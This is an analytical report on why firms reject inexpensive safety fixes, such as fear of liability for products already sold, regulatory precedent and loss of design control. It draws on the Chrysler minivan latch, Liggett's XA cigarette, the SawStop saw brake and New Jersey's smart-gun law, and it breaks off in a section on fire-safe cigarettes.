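# Why firms resist cheap safety fixes for reasons other than cost

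## What counts as a cheap fix and as a reason other than cost

Manufacturers sometimes refuse safety improvements that would add very little to the price of their products. Critics usually give four reasons other than cost: the improvement may look like an admission that earlier products were defective, lead to further regulation, let outsiders make design decisions, or remind buyers of a danger. A rival view is that the improvement cost more than the critics allowed, worked badly, or didn't get the attention of anyone senior. The best-known disputes concern cars, power tools and cigarettes, but the same question now arises for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

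In a July 1990 memo, Henry Cook of Chrysler's engineering department advised the general manager of the minivan programme against strengthening the rear-door latch. The latch fell short of Ford's and General Motors' specifications, and of the federal strength standard for side doors. Cook estimated that a latch meeting the federal standard would take 32 weeks to put into production and cost 25 to 50 cents more apiece, plus about $125,000 for tooling. But he reasoned that a better latch would undercut the position Chrysler was taking with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. NHTSA had told the company that April that minivan rear doors were about four times as likely as front doors to open in an accident.

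The memo became public through a lawsuit over the death of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who was thrown out of the rear door of his family's 1985 Dodge Caravan in a 1994 collision. The trial judge described the memo in an order that largely upheld the jury's verdict against Chrysler (Hawkins 1999, *Jimenez v. Chrysler Corp*). The rules for such an order required him to draw every reasonable inference in the family's favour, so his account presents the strongest version of the case against Chrysler.

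In this report, a cheap fix is a safety measure whose direct cost is small compared with both the product's price and the harm the measure would prevent. Direct cost means whatever it takes to build and run the fix: parts, engineering, royalties, computing and lost performance. Lost performance counts even when it is slight, as with snagged cargo. Chrysler's chief latch designer testified that the company's engineers had wanted a head on the post that the latch grips, but that the product planning department rejected the idea, ostensibly because a head might snag things being loaded into the van.

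Cook's latch passes the test comfortably. Chrysler eventually agreed to replace the latches on 4.5 million minivans from the 1984 to 1994 model years, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Fitting all of them with the better latch at the factory, at Cook's higher price, would have cost about $2.4 million. NHTSA concluded that latch failures might have killed some 37 people. If the stronger latch had saved only one in ten of them, the price would have been around $640,000 a life. (This is rough, since it applies a 1990 estimate to every model year and guesses at how well the latch would have worked.)

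A part that is cheap to install on the assembly line can be expensive to add after the product is sold. Hawkins put the cost of recalling the installed base of vans, those already sold and still in use without the fix, at $115 million or more.

### The firm's accounting

A firm that cares only about its profits adopts a fix when

liability avoided + lost sales avoided > direct cost + added liability on the installed base + expected burden of later rules + value of lost design freedom + sales lost to alarm.

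The left side is what the firm gains. Fewer future buyers get hurt and sue, and fewer customers leave because the product has a bad name. On the right, after direct cost, come four entries that correspond to the four motives:

- Added liability on the installed base is the extra money the firm expects to pay to owners of older units, in damages or recalls, because the fix makes those units look defective. Fear of this is the liability motive, and it extends to a fix that would make a rival's products look defective.
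- The expected burden of later rules is the cost of further regulation, multiplied by however much the fix raises the chance of getting it. This is the precedent motive: accepting one safety rule makes the next one easier to impose.
- Lost design freedom is what the firm gives up when regulators, courts or outside testers decide how it builds its product. Unwillingness to give that up is the control motive.
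- Sales lost to alarm come from buyers who see the safety measure, think about the hazard for the first time, and buy less or go to a rival. This is the marketing motive.

These indirect costs can easily be much larger than the direct cost of a fix. Chrysler sold roughly 400,000 of the vans a year, so Cook's latch would have cost it about $330,000 in the first year, tooling included. If changing the latch raised the probability of a $115 million recall by just 0.3 percentage points, the added expected cost would match the cost of the latch. Alarm could be as expensive as a recall, since a 10% fall in minivan sales for one year would have cost Chrysler about $150 million by Hawkins's figures. Claims against Chrysler were growing too. It knew of at least ten for death or serious injury when Cook wrote his memo, and of more than thirty over rear-door openings by February 1994.

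Everything in this inequality is a cost in the economist's sense. Lawsuits, recalls, compliance work and lost customers all cost money, so a firm that turns down a 50-cent part to avoid a $115 million recall is minimising its costs. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) likewise treats damages as an expense that raises the cost of selling an unsafe product. "A reason other than cost" can therefore only mean a reason other than direct cost.

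The entries are still worth separating because they respond to different remedies. A subsidy or a cheaper licence lowers the direct cost but does nothing about the installed base. Legal protection for firms that improve their products is the obvious remedy for the liability motive. A regulator can weaken the precedent motive by committing in advance to the limits of a rule, and the control motive by letting manufacturers choose the method. If firms fear causing alarm, a requirement that binds every seller at once ensures that none suffers for going first. A government that misidentifies the motive may subsidize parts whose price was not the obstacle.

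The entries also differ in whether they are losses to society or only to the firm. Parts and engineering hours use up society's resources, so a fix whose direct cost is too high may deserve to be rejected. Compensation for people already injured mostly moves money from the firm to them, so the public would have wanted a fix that the firm rejects only to avoid paying it. Lost design freedom and alarm are harder to classify, since a clumsy rule can make products worse and a needless scare can push buyers towards something more dangerous.

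### Product liability in outline

Product liability law lets a person injured by a product recover money from its maker or seller. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) quote the standard American formulation from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law compiled by legal scholars and judges, which says that a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. The defect may be in manufacturing, where a particular unit came out wrong, or in design, where the plan is flawed and so every unit has the flaw. A finding of a design defect in one van is in effect a finding about every van built to that design, which is why the number of vans already in use matters so much.

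Under negligence, the injured person must show that the maker took less than reasonable care, while the competing standard of strict liability makes the maker pay for harm from a defect however careful it was. The two standards differ less for designs than these definitions suggest. Givelber (2005), in *Pure Smoke*, a study of the tobacco industry's search for a safer cigarette, argues that American courts have rarely condemned a design without finding unreasonable behaviour behind it, whatever they called the test. He adds that firms may not have believed this, because they learned the law from their lawyers, who tend to describe the worst case as the likely one.

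To show that a design was unreasonable, an injured person usually points to a feasible safer design that was available at the time, at a tolerable cost, and would have prevented or reduced the injury. Givelber notes that a producer cannot be at fault for failing to make a safer version if none is possible. In the Jimenez case, experts on both sides agreed that a head on the latch post would have kept the door shut. Sergio's mother had run a red light, but that did not affect Chrysler's liability for the latch, because courts hold carmakers responsible for designs that worsen injuries, whoever caused the crash.

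A cheap fix therefore has an awkward double effect. It protects the next buyer, and it shows the previous buyer's lawyer that a safer design was possible and what it cost. (An evidence rule limits how lawyers may use later fixes, with many exceptions.)

Punitive damages punish the defendant and are added to ordinary damages, which compensate the victim. In South Carolina, where the Jimenez family sued, they require clear and convincing proof of reckless, willful or wanton conduct. The jury awarded $12.5 million in compensation and $250 million in punitive damages. Hawkins reduced the compensation to $9 million but left the punitive award unchanged, citing the legal scholar David Owen's view that manufacturers who know of a serious hazard and refuse a feasible, inexpensive correction deserve punishment. On that reasoning, a manufacturer that refuses a fix runs a greater risk of punitive damages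 if the fix is cheap.

In *Jimenez v. DaimlerChrysler Corporation*, the appeals judges Niemeyer and Luttig (2001) threw out the $250 million and ordered a new trial on the design claims. They asked what Chrysler knew when it designed and sold the 1985 van. Its engineers had built the first minivan, no federal standard covered rear-door latches, and treating the rear door as a cargo door was a rational choice at the time. Anything Chrysler concealed later could at most show a guilty conscience about its later conduct. The ruling left open why Chrysler turned down the better latch in 1990.

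### How anyone infers a motive

Nobody can observe a firm's motives directly. Garber (1998) concedes that researchers studying liability can at best infer how it affects firms' choices, and only by assuming something about what the firms want. The evidence for such inferences consists of public statements, internal documents, testimony and conduct, and each is biased in a different direction.

Public statements are the easiest evidence to find and usually the least useful. In the 1995 agreement over the latches, Chrysler maintained that there was no safety defect and agreed to replace them as a voluntary "service action", a milder step than a recall. After the appeal, a company statement carried by The Auto Channel (2001) said the van was designed to meet or exceed every applicable federal standard, but no standard applied to the latch. A firm in this position is addressing jurors, regulators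 and buyers at once. It has a strong reason to deny a defect whether or not its own engineers believe there is one, so the denial is very weak evidence either way.

Internal documents are better, because employees write them for colleagues and often before any dispute begins. But outsiders see them mainly when a lawsuit forces the firm to release them, and the firm's opponents then choose which ones to show. The firm may already have chosen which records to create or keep. According to Hawkins, Chrysler destroyed the papers from a 1985 project to strengthen the latch, shredded records of left-side crash tests in 1988 while keeping those of frontal tests, and told staff in 1992 to write nothing down about the latch. Chrysler attributed the 1988 destruction to its routine record-keeping policy.

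Firms also have a more respectable reason to keep few written records of their safety decisions. Viscusi reports an experiment in which mock jurors imposed punitive damages on a company that had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety measure, even though it had used the same method and value for a human life as NHTSA. A firm that expects to be punished for such an analysis will avoid writing one, and its records will then make it look more careless than it was.

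Later accounts distort the documents further. On its website, the Joye Law Firm, which represented the Jimenez family, attributes the 1990 memo to the general manager of the minivan programme. According to the court record, Cook wrote it to the general manager, so it is one employee's advice and the manager's own reasons are unknown. Viscusi errs in the other direction, saying that jurors punished Chrysler for doing a risk analysis and leaving out that the appeals court reversed the award. As Hawkins relates it, Cook's objection was about the company's position with the regulator, not whether the latch was worth 50 cents.

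Even an authentic memo with a stated reason can fit more than one motive. In 1990 NHTSA was asking about doors that came open, which could end in a recall, and was also considering whether to extend the side-door standard to rear doors, which Chrysler opposed. "Undercutting our position" could refer to the company's position on the doors that came open, which would make liability the motive for Cook's advice, or to its position on the standard, which would make precedent the motive. Tobacco files have the same problem. Givelber found that cigarette companies avoided health claims for some brands because such claims might suggest that other brands were unhealthy, bring in federal regulators, and help people who sued, but he could not isolate the effect of any one of these fears.

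Testimony can supply a reason that is missing from the documents. Paul Sheridan, who chaired a minivan safety team at Chrysler, testified that when management rejected another latch proposal in April 1993, an official told him that a change "would indict everything we have done in the field." That reason is almost entirely about liability, but Sheridan was recalling someone else's words four years later. He had by then sued the company, according to WardsAuto's *Chrysler nixes fixes* (1995), and Chrysler called him "disgruntled". Chrysler's witnesses had interests too. Its designated witness on the latch swore that no employee could recall why the company had altered the part in 1988.

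Chrysler made that alteration partway through the 1988 model year, without announcing it. It began putting a head on the latch post, a different fix from the stronger latch that Cook priced two years later. A company's actions are harder to fake than its statements, but they don't explain its motives. Chrysler would not have made the change if it had regarded any change as a confession, but an unannounced change is about what one would expect if it feared only changes that outsiders would notice. Niemeyer and Luttig took the simpler view that the company had learned of a problem and corrected it.

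## The view that firms fear admitting past products were defective

Long before modern product liability law, judges worried that people would leave hazards unfixed if a fix could be used against them in court. Givelber gives the example of an owner who lights a dark staircase the day after a guest falls down it. If the guest's lawyer can tell the jury about the new light, the owner has a reason to leave the stairs dark. American courts therefore don't let lawyers use a subsequent remedial measure, which is a fix that follows an injury and would have made it less likely, as proof that the owner was at fault. The rule has many exceptions, but judges and legislators evidently took the liability motive seriously, since they were willing to keep relevant evidence from juries to weaken that motive.

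A manufacturer that makes its product safer may seem to admit that earlier versions were defective, and it may have sold those to a million people. If the fix also suggests that rivals' products are defective, the rivals have a reason to stop the firm from adopting it.

### A fix that incriminates the firm's own products

François Castaing, then Chrysler's head of vehicle engineering, made this argument in *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, a paper for a National Academy of Engineering symposium in September 1993. He says that lawyers often present a quick design change to jurors as an admission that the old design was faulty, and that manufacturers may therefore be slower to improve their products. He doesn't mention latches, but by Paul Sheridan's account, Chrysler's management had turned down a latch proposal five months before the symposium because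 it would imply that the vans already on the road were defective.

In his hypothetical example, an engineer thinks of an antilock brake that pulses 20 times a second instead of five, which would give drivers more control and cost less to build than the existing system. She writes a proposal. If someone later sues over the existing brakes, the proposal becomes evidence that the company knew they were deficient. Because the new brake is cheaper, direct cost could not be a reason to refuse it. The legal risk begins when she writes the proposal, before the company has decided anything.

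Sontag (1994), in *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation*, describes a similar caution among makers of aircraft parts. He writes that engineers must be ready to explain why an improvement does not correct an earlier mistake. In 1992 a lawyer questioned an engineering manager at his company, the ignition-system maker Unison Industries, for a day and a half about ten-year-old notebooks and memos. The manager had designed the product in question for a previous employer.

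Sontag also illustrates how large the liability for old units can be. Cessna stopped making piston-engine aircraft in 1986, yet in 1993 it was still paying $20 million a year in product liability expenses and defending about 200 lawsuits over aircraft it had already made. Sontag thought a foreign manufacturer could charge less than Cessna because it would have few old planes in the United States, though it would face the same liability for each new plane it sold there.

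Both men wanted to curb product lawsuits, and the insurer Aetna paid part of the project's costs, according to the symposium volume, *Product Liability and Innovation* (Hunziker and Jones, 1994). Neither man names a safety fix that his company held back, though naming one would have been imprudent. Their papers are good evidence that senior engineers worried about how a fix would look in court, but much weaker evidence that this worry stopped any particular fix.

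The same worry can stop a firm from looking for a fix. Givelber describes a 1966 meeting at which lawyers and scientists from American Tobacco discussed what research the company should do. Ernest Wynder, an outside scientist, had produced skin tumours in mice by painting them with condensed cigarette smoke. A company lawyer warned that if American Tobacco ran similar experiments, its opponents would call this an admission that such experiments were meaningful. R.J. Reynolds had a biology laboratory from 1965 but closed it in 1970 and laid off the scientists. One of them said Reynolds didn't want to collect information that might be used against it, while company officials said an industry research body could do the animal tests more efficiently.

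### How old units can outweigh new ones

Fear of liability for past products can lead a firm to reject even a very cheap fix. Suppose a firm has one million old units in use that lead to 1,000 claims a year for $200,000 each. Plaintiffs win 30% of the time, so the firm pays $60 million a year. If a fix raised their win rate on the old units to 40%, because lawyers could point to it as a safer design, the firm would pay $80 million a year, or $20 million more.

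The firm sells 200,000 new units a year, and the fix costs $2 a unit, or $0.4 million. Without the fix, each year's new units would bring 200 claims a year and cost the firm $12 million. If the fix works fully, the firm saves that $12 million in the first year. It saves $24 million in the second, when two years' worth of safer units are in use. If all the old units stay in service, the results in millions of dollars are:

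| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on new units | 12.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Cost of the fix | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Extra paid on old units | −20.0 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Result for the year | −8.4 | +3.6 | +15.6 |
| Running total | −8.4 | −4.8 | +10.8 |

The decision therefore depends on the manager's time horizon and hardly at all on the $2 part. A manager who answers for this year's results, or even for the next two years together, would reject the fix, while one who expects to be in charge in three years would adopt it.

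Leaving out the small cost of the part, the fix begins to pay in year *t* if

*t* × (new units a year ÷ old units) > (rise in the win rate ÷ original win rate).

Here the left side is *t* ÷ 5 and the right side is one third, so the fix begins to pay in the second year.

Waiting makes a fix harder to adopt. If the firm had acted when it had only 200,000 old units, the extra payments on them would have been $4 million, and the fix would have earned $7.6 million in its first year. Christopher Mueller and Laird Kirkpatrick also write, in a treatise on evidence that Givelber quotes, that the earlier in a production run a firm makes a change, the more likely the change is to pay for itself. A firm that puts off a fix for a few years, perhaps just through inattention, may find that the fix has become too incriminating to make.

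Firms that nearly always win in court have the most to fear. Suppose plaintiffs currently win only 5% of cases and the fix would raise that to 15%. The old units still cost an extra $20 million a year, but each year's new units would have cost only $2 million a year without the fix, so the fix saves much less. It would not begin to pay until the eleventh year. Cigarette and table-saw makers were close to this position because they could usually tell a jury that everyone knows the product is dangerous.

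The calculation also assumes that the win rate stays at 30% if the firm does nothing, which may be too generous to the firm. Mueller and Kirkpatrick think a mass producer that knows of a problem and leaves it alone risks more claims, punitive damages and a bad reputation, and that these risks are usually reason enough to make the fix. The ten-point rise is also an assumption, and the strength of the liability motive depends on how firmly a firm believes in a rise of roughly that size.

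### A fix that incriminates rivals

A safety feature may be cheap and common by the time a product case comes to trial, even if it was neither when the defendant built the product. Brundage (2020), in *Getting Evidence of Industry Practice Admitted in Product Liability Litigation*, suggests that defendants respond partly by showing jurors that competitors didn't offer the feature at the time either. Firms lose that defence as soon as one competitor sells the feature.

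A firm considering a fix has no obvious reason to care that it would incriminate rivals, and may even welcome that. The firm isn't liable for its rivals' products, and their customers may switch to its safer one. So the fear of incriminating rivals can only stop a fix if the rivals can punish a firm that adopts it, or persuade the firm that they would all lose together. The two best-known cases, a cigarette and a saw, differ mainly on this point.

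### Liggett's XA cigarette

Liggett, the smallest of the six major American cigarette makers, hired the consulting firm A.D. Little in the 1950s to repeat Wynder's experiments, and the mice again developed tumours, according to SourceWatch's *Palladium cigarette*. SourceWatch is a wiki whose tobacco coverage received funding from the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking group. After the mouse results, Liggett's scientists looked for a way to make the smoke less dangerous. They developed a cigarette, code-named XA, with palladium and magnesium nitrate in the tobacco. The additive acted as a catalyst, so the tobacco burned more completely and the smoke carried fewer harmful by-products, according to SourceWatch's *Project XA*.

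The same page says the project took twelve years and cost $15 million, while the wiki's page on Liggett (SourceWatch) says it began in 1968, cost $14 million and was an internal success by 1979. Liggett never sold the cigarette.

The best-known explanation comes from James Mold, Liggett's assistant research director, who testified in a wrongful-death case that the company dropped XA, its safer cigarette, in about 1979 because it feared lawsuits. SourceWatch's *James D. Mold* quotes him as saying that his superiors felt such a cigarette "would seriously indict them". According to SourceWatch's *Thomas Mold*, which gets his first name wrong, he said he heard in 1979 that the executives had voted against a safer cigarette on their lawyers' advice. He also said, according to the same page, that the company did not let his team publish its results. Mold knew the science at first hand, but his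 account of the decision relied on what others had told him.

Washington State sued the tobacco industry in 1996, alleging among other things that the companies had conspired to keep safer cigarettes off the market (Washington Attorney General, 1998). In August 1998 a judge ruled that the state could question Lawrence Meyer, a former tobacco-company lawyer, who was expected to say that other companies had threatened to retaliate if Liggett continued with XA (Seattle Times, *Ex-Tobacco Attorney Can Testify, Judge Rules*, 1998).

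Meyer said at the trial that a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, a larger rival, thought XA would ruin both the industry and Liggett. The lawyer warned that if Liggett went ahead, it could no longer take part in the industry's joint defence against lawsuits. This account comes from *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, a newspaper story reposted by the Media Awareness Project.

If Meyer was right, the larger companies could punish a firm that broke ranks through the joint defence. Givelber notes that cigarette companies tried to win each case partly by exhausting the plaintiff's money and willpower, which a small company would have found hard to do alone. Liggett had less than 5% of the market by then, so most of XA's harm to the industry's legal position would have fallen on other companies. Its share of past smokers was larger, since it had once been one of the leading companies.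 Meyer said that XA could have transformed Liggett's position, so without an outside threat the company had a good reason to go ahead.

Selling XA as a safer cigarette would have been unusually damaging to the industry's defence. The companies were telling juries that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, and also that smokers knew the risks and had accepted them. Calling one cigarette safer would contradict the claim that ordinary ones were harmless. It would also let smokers argue that they had accepted the risks only because nobody had offered them a safer version. As late as 1989, a Brown & Williamson lawyer objected to a plan for modified cigarettes, arguing that no cigarette could be safer than another.

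A mid-1980s memo by lawyers for a third company, R.J. Reynolds, lends some support to Mold and Meyer. In the memo, which Givelber quotes, the lawyers wrote that Liggett had cancelled its plans because it feared litigation and was under pressure from competitors, and had then used its patent to keep others from making the cigarette. Reynolds had no interest in helping people who sued tobacco companies. But defence lawyers write such memos partly to anticipate the other side's arguments, so this may not have been their own conclusion.

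The companies denied the general charge. Steven McCormick, speaking for Brown & Williamson, told the Washington jury that the evidence didn't support a conspiracy to hide the health effects of smoking, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. The jury never decided between him and Meyer because the companies settled, after talks that began about ten weeks into the trial, according to Bainbridge Review's *Going toe to toe with Big Tobacco* (2000).

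Other courts were less receptive to the charge. In the 1988 trial over the death of Rose Cipollone, a smoker, jurors found no proof that Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard had conspired to misrepresent the dangers of smoking (Los Angeles Times' *Firm Held Liable in Smoking Death*). The judge had already dismissed the claim about a safer cigarette because Cipollone's husband hadn't shown that the companies' failure to sell one was a legal cause of the harm (*Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*), so the ruling didn't depend on why XA stayed off the market.

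Judge Kessler, who heard the federal government's case against the tobacco industry, concluded in 2006 that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. Her finding is harder to dismiss because she found overwhelming evidence for most of the other allegations, including that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents (Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*).

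There are other reasons to doubt that liability alone ended XA. It may not have been cheap, because it used palladium, a precious metal. It may also have done little to make smoking safer, because a result on mouse skin doesn't establish that people would get less cancer, and Reynolds concluded in its own documents that the only way to remove the problem was not to burn the tobacco.

Reynolds then spent the 1980s developing such a product, Premier, which heated tobacco without burning it. Its lawyers prepared arguments for why being able to make Premier did not mean the company had been at fault for not making it earlier. Reynolds went ahead even though it had far more past customers than Liggett, so the fear of incriminating old products was not always decisive, even in the industry where it was probably strongest. Givelber thinks that dislike of federal regulation, marketing worries and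 opposition from public health groups may have mattered more. Liggett's executives probably did worry about lawsuits, since a company scientist and a rival's lawyers both gave that reason, but it is much less clear that they would have shelved a cigarette smokers were eager to buy.

### The table-saw brake

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, wondered whether he could stop a table saw's blade quickly enough to save the user's fingers. His device runs a weak electric signal through the blade. Wood barely affects the signal, but a person who touches the blade absorbs part of it. When a sensor detects the change, a spring drives an aluminium wedge into the teeth and the blade drops below the table. This takes about three thousandths of a second, according to Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?*, and usually leaves a nick where the user might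 have lost a finger. Gass and three friends founded a company, SawStop, to license the device. They showed it at a woodworking fair in August 2000, using a hot dog in place of a finger, and in November briefed the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group.

Before the brake, saw makers could argue that everyone knew saws were dangerous and that people who got hurt had usually been careless or had taken off the guard. The brake weakened that defence even though the saws already in use had not changed. In *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*, Adler (2017) gives the reasoning from the point of view of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator. A risk that was once reasonable can become unreasonable when technology can reduce it.

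Ryobi, a large supplier to Home Depot, came closest to a deal. In January 2002 it sent SawStop a signed licence agreement. Ryobi would study whether the brake was feasible and, if so, put it into its saws within 18 months. SawStop would get 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to as much as 8% if the industry widely adopted the brake. This royalty was on top of the cost of the brake itself, which the two sides disputed. Gass says he returned the contract so that Ryobi could correct a small typing error and never got it back, although Ryobi assured him for months that it wanted to proceed.

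Ryobi has given two explanations, and neither is about liability. Its lawyer told a jury years later that the company had been going through an acquisition and eventually lost interest. Robert Bugos, its former general counsel, said in a deposition that SawStop had always asked for too much. That is hard to reconcile with a signed agreement that set the royalty, though Ryobi may have had second thoughts about the higher rate.

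Other people in the industry did mention the fear of incriminating rivals. David Peot, Ryobi's former director of advanced technologies, described it almost exactly when he testified to a feeling that if one company improved a product in a way that affected product liability, manufacturers without the improvement could be at a disadvantage. Peot had worked with the trade group for more than 30 years. In April 2002 the writer of a Bosch memo predicted that a competitor's technology would virtually eliminate amputations and would "create a new and significant liability concern for our corporation". According to the minutes of the Power Tool Institute's product liability committee, the brake's appearance at the woodworking fair had already increased the companies' exposure.

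Peter Domeny chaired that committee and was Bosch's director of product safety. Gass recalls Domeny telling him that the brake kept him awake at night, wondering how the industry could defend itself in court. Under oath in 2008, Domeny agreed that they had discussed the liability implications, but not in the way Gass described. He said he didn't think he had talked to Gass about his sleep. In public, the manufacturers defended their decision by citing the brake's cost, its false alarms and Gass's patents.

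These internal documents are better evidence than the testimony about XA. They establish that the manufacturers saw the brake as a legal threat, but not that anyone turned it down for that reason. The Bosch memo is about what would happen if a competitor sold the brake, which Bosch could not prevent by refusing to use it. Gass used liability as a selling point, telling one executive that his company would be liable for the injuries if it didn't adopt the brake.

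The hypothetical firm shows how the same fear can support both positions. While nobody sells the fix, adopting it costs the firm $8.4 million in the first year. Once a rival sells it, plaintiffs' lawyers can point to the rival's product, and suppose their win rate rises to 40% whether or not the firm adopts the fix. The firm then loses the extra $20 million on old units either way, but it can spend $0.4 million on the fix to avoid $16 million a year in claims on new units, a gain of $15.6 million in the first year. So a firm that fears liability should want to keep a fix off the market, but should hurry to adopt it once a rival sells it.

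Keeping the brake off the market would have been worth a great deal to table saw makers. Salon gives industry figures of about 9.5 million table saws in use and 500,000 sold a year, a ratio of 19 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for the hypothetical firm. With the same win rates and an unchanging stock of old saws, a fix would not begin to pay until the seventh year, even before counting the cost of the brake.

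After the licence talks failed, five manufacturers including Ryobi, Bosch and Black & Decker formed a joint venture to develop their own way of preventing blade injuries. They notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to avoid antitrust objections. Peot testified that these companies were fierce competitors and that he had never before seen them agree to develop something together.

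The five companies may have formed the joint venture for an innocent reason, to share the cost of finding a design that avoided Gass's patents. But a joint project also suits companies that are afraid of incriminating one another, because if they all adopt a fix at the same time, none of them has to explain to a jury why a competitor's saw was safer. The venture ended in 2009 with a system that its members called superior to SawStop's. When Salon published its article, no saw on the market had the system, and the industry blamed SawStop's patents.

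SawStop raised $3 million and began selling its own saws in 2004. Like the foreign aircraft makers that Sontag described, it had no old products that a safer design could make look defective. Liggett had fewer past customers who might sue than its larger rivals did. If fear of liability discourages firms from selling safer products, we would expect firms with few or no past customers to be more willing to sell them. But newcomers and small firms also have the most customers to win from competitors, so they would be keener on a new product even if nobody ever sued.

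The liability motive explains the years before 2004 better than the years after. Once SawStop's saws were on sale, any injured user's lawyer could show a jury that a safer design was feasible, whether or not the large manufacturers used it. By holding out, those manufacturers could still tell jurors that no other major brand had the brake. That argument helps in court, but probably not enough to explain why they held out for years. Their complaints about cost and patents must explain much of the rest.

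## The view that firms fear further rules and losing control of design

A manufacturer that faces little risk of losing a lawsuit may still refuse a cheap fix because it fears what a regulator might do next. In 1990, for instance, Chrysler opposed extending the federal side-door standard to rear doors. If it had then built its rear latches to that standard, it would have had trouble arguing that the standard was unsuitable for them.

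Fear of further rules and fear of losing control of design should lead firms to act differently. A firm that fears further rules will oppose even a lenient rule because others may follow it. It might make the same fix voluntarily, as long as doing so didn't help the case for a rule. A firm that wants control over design should accept a rule that sets a target and leaves the method to its engineers. It will object to a detailed specification, or to an outside body that interprets one, even if its products already comply.

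### How one rule can make the next easier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will make decision B, which you oppose. The risk depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw a clear line between A and B, not on whether someone could.

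Volokh's main example is whether registering guns makes it more likely that the government will confiscate them. Registration might lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege, or it might seem too small a change to fight. It might give gun-control groups momentum, or discourage people from buying guns, which would leave fewer voters opposed to confiscation. The police would also know which homes have guns, and might have legal grounds to search them. Volokh thinks only these last two effects are fairly plausible in this case. Neither requires anyone to change their mind about whether confiscation is right.

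He uses an example about street cameras to show how falling costs can change a vote. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of the people who want either kind of camera would vote against them because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition fails with 42% of the vote, while one for plain cameras passes with 56%. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so all of the 60% vote for it. The people who voted for plain cameras because they wanted only those have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

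Safety regulation requires similar setup work. To write its first rule for an industry, an agency needs legal authority over the product, staff who understand it, a way to test it and data on injuries. It can reuse all of these for the second rule. Volokh says little about agencies, though he thinks much of his analysis may apply to them.

After the first rule passes, the industry also can no longer argue that the government has no business designing its product, and can only dispute whether a particular rule is worth the trouble. Volokh adds that people often take the existence of a law as a sign that it is sensible, and that legislators judge a movement's strength by whether it won its last fight. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a handgun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer announced that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun owners'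 lobby, had lost its stranglehold on Congress. One newspaper expressed hope that the momentum would bring higher fees for gun makers.

A small chance of a costly rule, like a small chance of a recall, can outweigh the price of a part. But the same reasoning can favour accepting a modest rule, because, as Volokh points out, blocking it may enrage the public and make a drastic one more likely. Often, one rule does not lead to a stricter one. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain ones and 30% want face recognition, and voters at each extreme prefer plain cameras to the opposite extreme. The moderates can then pass plain cameras with the votes of those who want face recognition, and block face recognition with the votes of those who want no cameras. A firm that cites precedent should therefore be able to explain how the first rule would change the cost of the next one or the votes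 for it.

Volokh also describes a loss to everyone else, which he calls the slippery slope inefficiency. Most people may agree that a measure is good, yet it fails because some of them fear what it would lead to. His main remedy is to rule out the feared measure. For instance, a constitutional right to own guns might make gun owners more willing to accept registration. The equivalent for a product would be a law that lets an agency regulate only one hazard.

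### New Jersey's law on personalised handguns

A personalised handgun, or smart gun, is one that only an authorised user can fire. In 2002 New Jersey tried to encourage manufacturers to develop them. Under New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, the state would forbid dealers to sell almost any other kind of handgun about three years after its attorney general reported that smart guns were available. Two years after the report, the attorney general would order the police to list the approved models, which could take six months, and the ban would follow about six months later. The law exempted antiques, guns for the police and the military, and guns for certain shooting competitions.

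Under the law, smart guns counted as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model to a dealer "in New Jersey or any other state". This was a lower threshold than the first retail sale, which people often say would have triggered the ban. A prototype didn't qualify, and the attorney general had to determine that the gun met the reliability standards its maker applied to ordinary handguns.

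Arguments about precedent usually depend on a guess about how people will vote later, but New Jersey's legislature had already written the next restriction into the law. A Maryland dealer who stocked a single smart gun model could start the process that would end the sale of ordinary handguns in New Jersey. Gun owners who didn't mind other people buying smart guns therefore had a good reason to keep them out of every shop in the country.

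In 2014, gun shops in California and Maryland became associated with the Armatix iP1, a German pistol designed to fire only near a matching wristwatch. Gun owners who knew about the New Jersey law were furious, and the Maryland dealer received death threats. Both shops distanced themselves from the pistol.

The law gave a company that made only smart guns no reason to hold back, since a ban on its competitors' products would have been very good for business. The makers, sellers and owners of ordinary handguns had something to lose, and a shop that sold both kinds depended on those owners for most of its income. Liggett was in a similar position if Lawrence Meyer was right about the threats from its larger rivals, though with smart guns most of the pressure came from customers. When customers punish a seller for setting a precedent, it is hard to tell whether the seller fears the precedent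 itself or just the loss of sales.

The law was meant to speed up the development of smart guns, but the episode suggests that it slowed it, at least in 2014. It is much less clear that smart guns would have sold well without the law. The NRA argues in *Smith & Wesson’s Clinton-Era Agreement Resurrected in Canadian Lawsuit* (2025) that the technology is far from dependable, and cites a smart gun with security features that were easy to defeat. The NRA opposes any mandate, but people buying a gun for self-defence have an obvious reason to worry about a lock that might fail. New Jersey never found that a qualifying gun was available, and the ban never took effect.

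### Fire-safe cigarettes

A cigarette dropped on a sofa can smoulder long enough to set it alight. Such fires killed 830 civilians in the United States in 2001, according to *The Effect of the New York State Cigarette Fire Safety Standard* (Alpert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005). Manufacturers can reduce the danger by adding thin bands to the cigarette paper. The bands restrict the oxygen that reaches the burning tip, so the cigarette tends to go out if nobody is smoking it.

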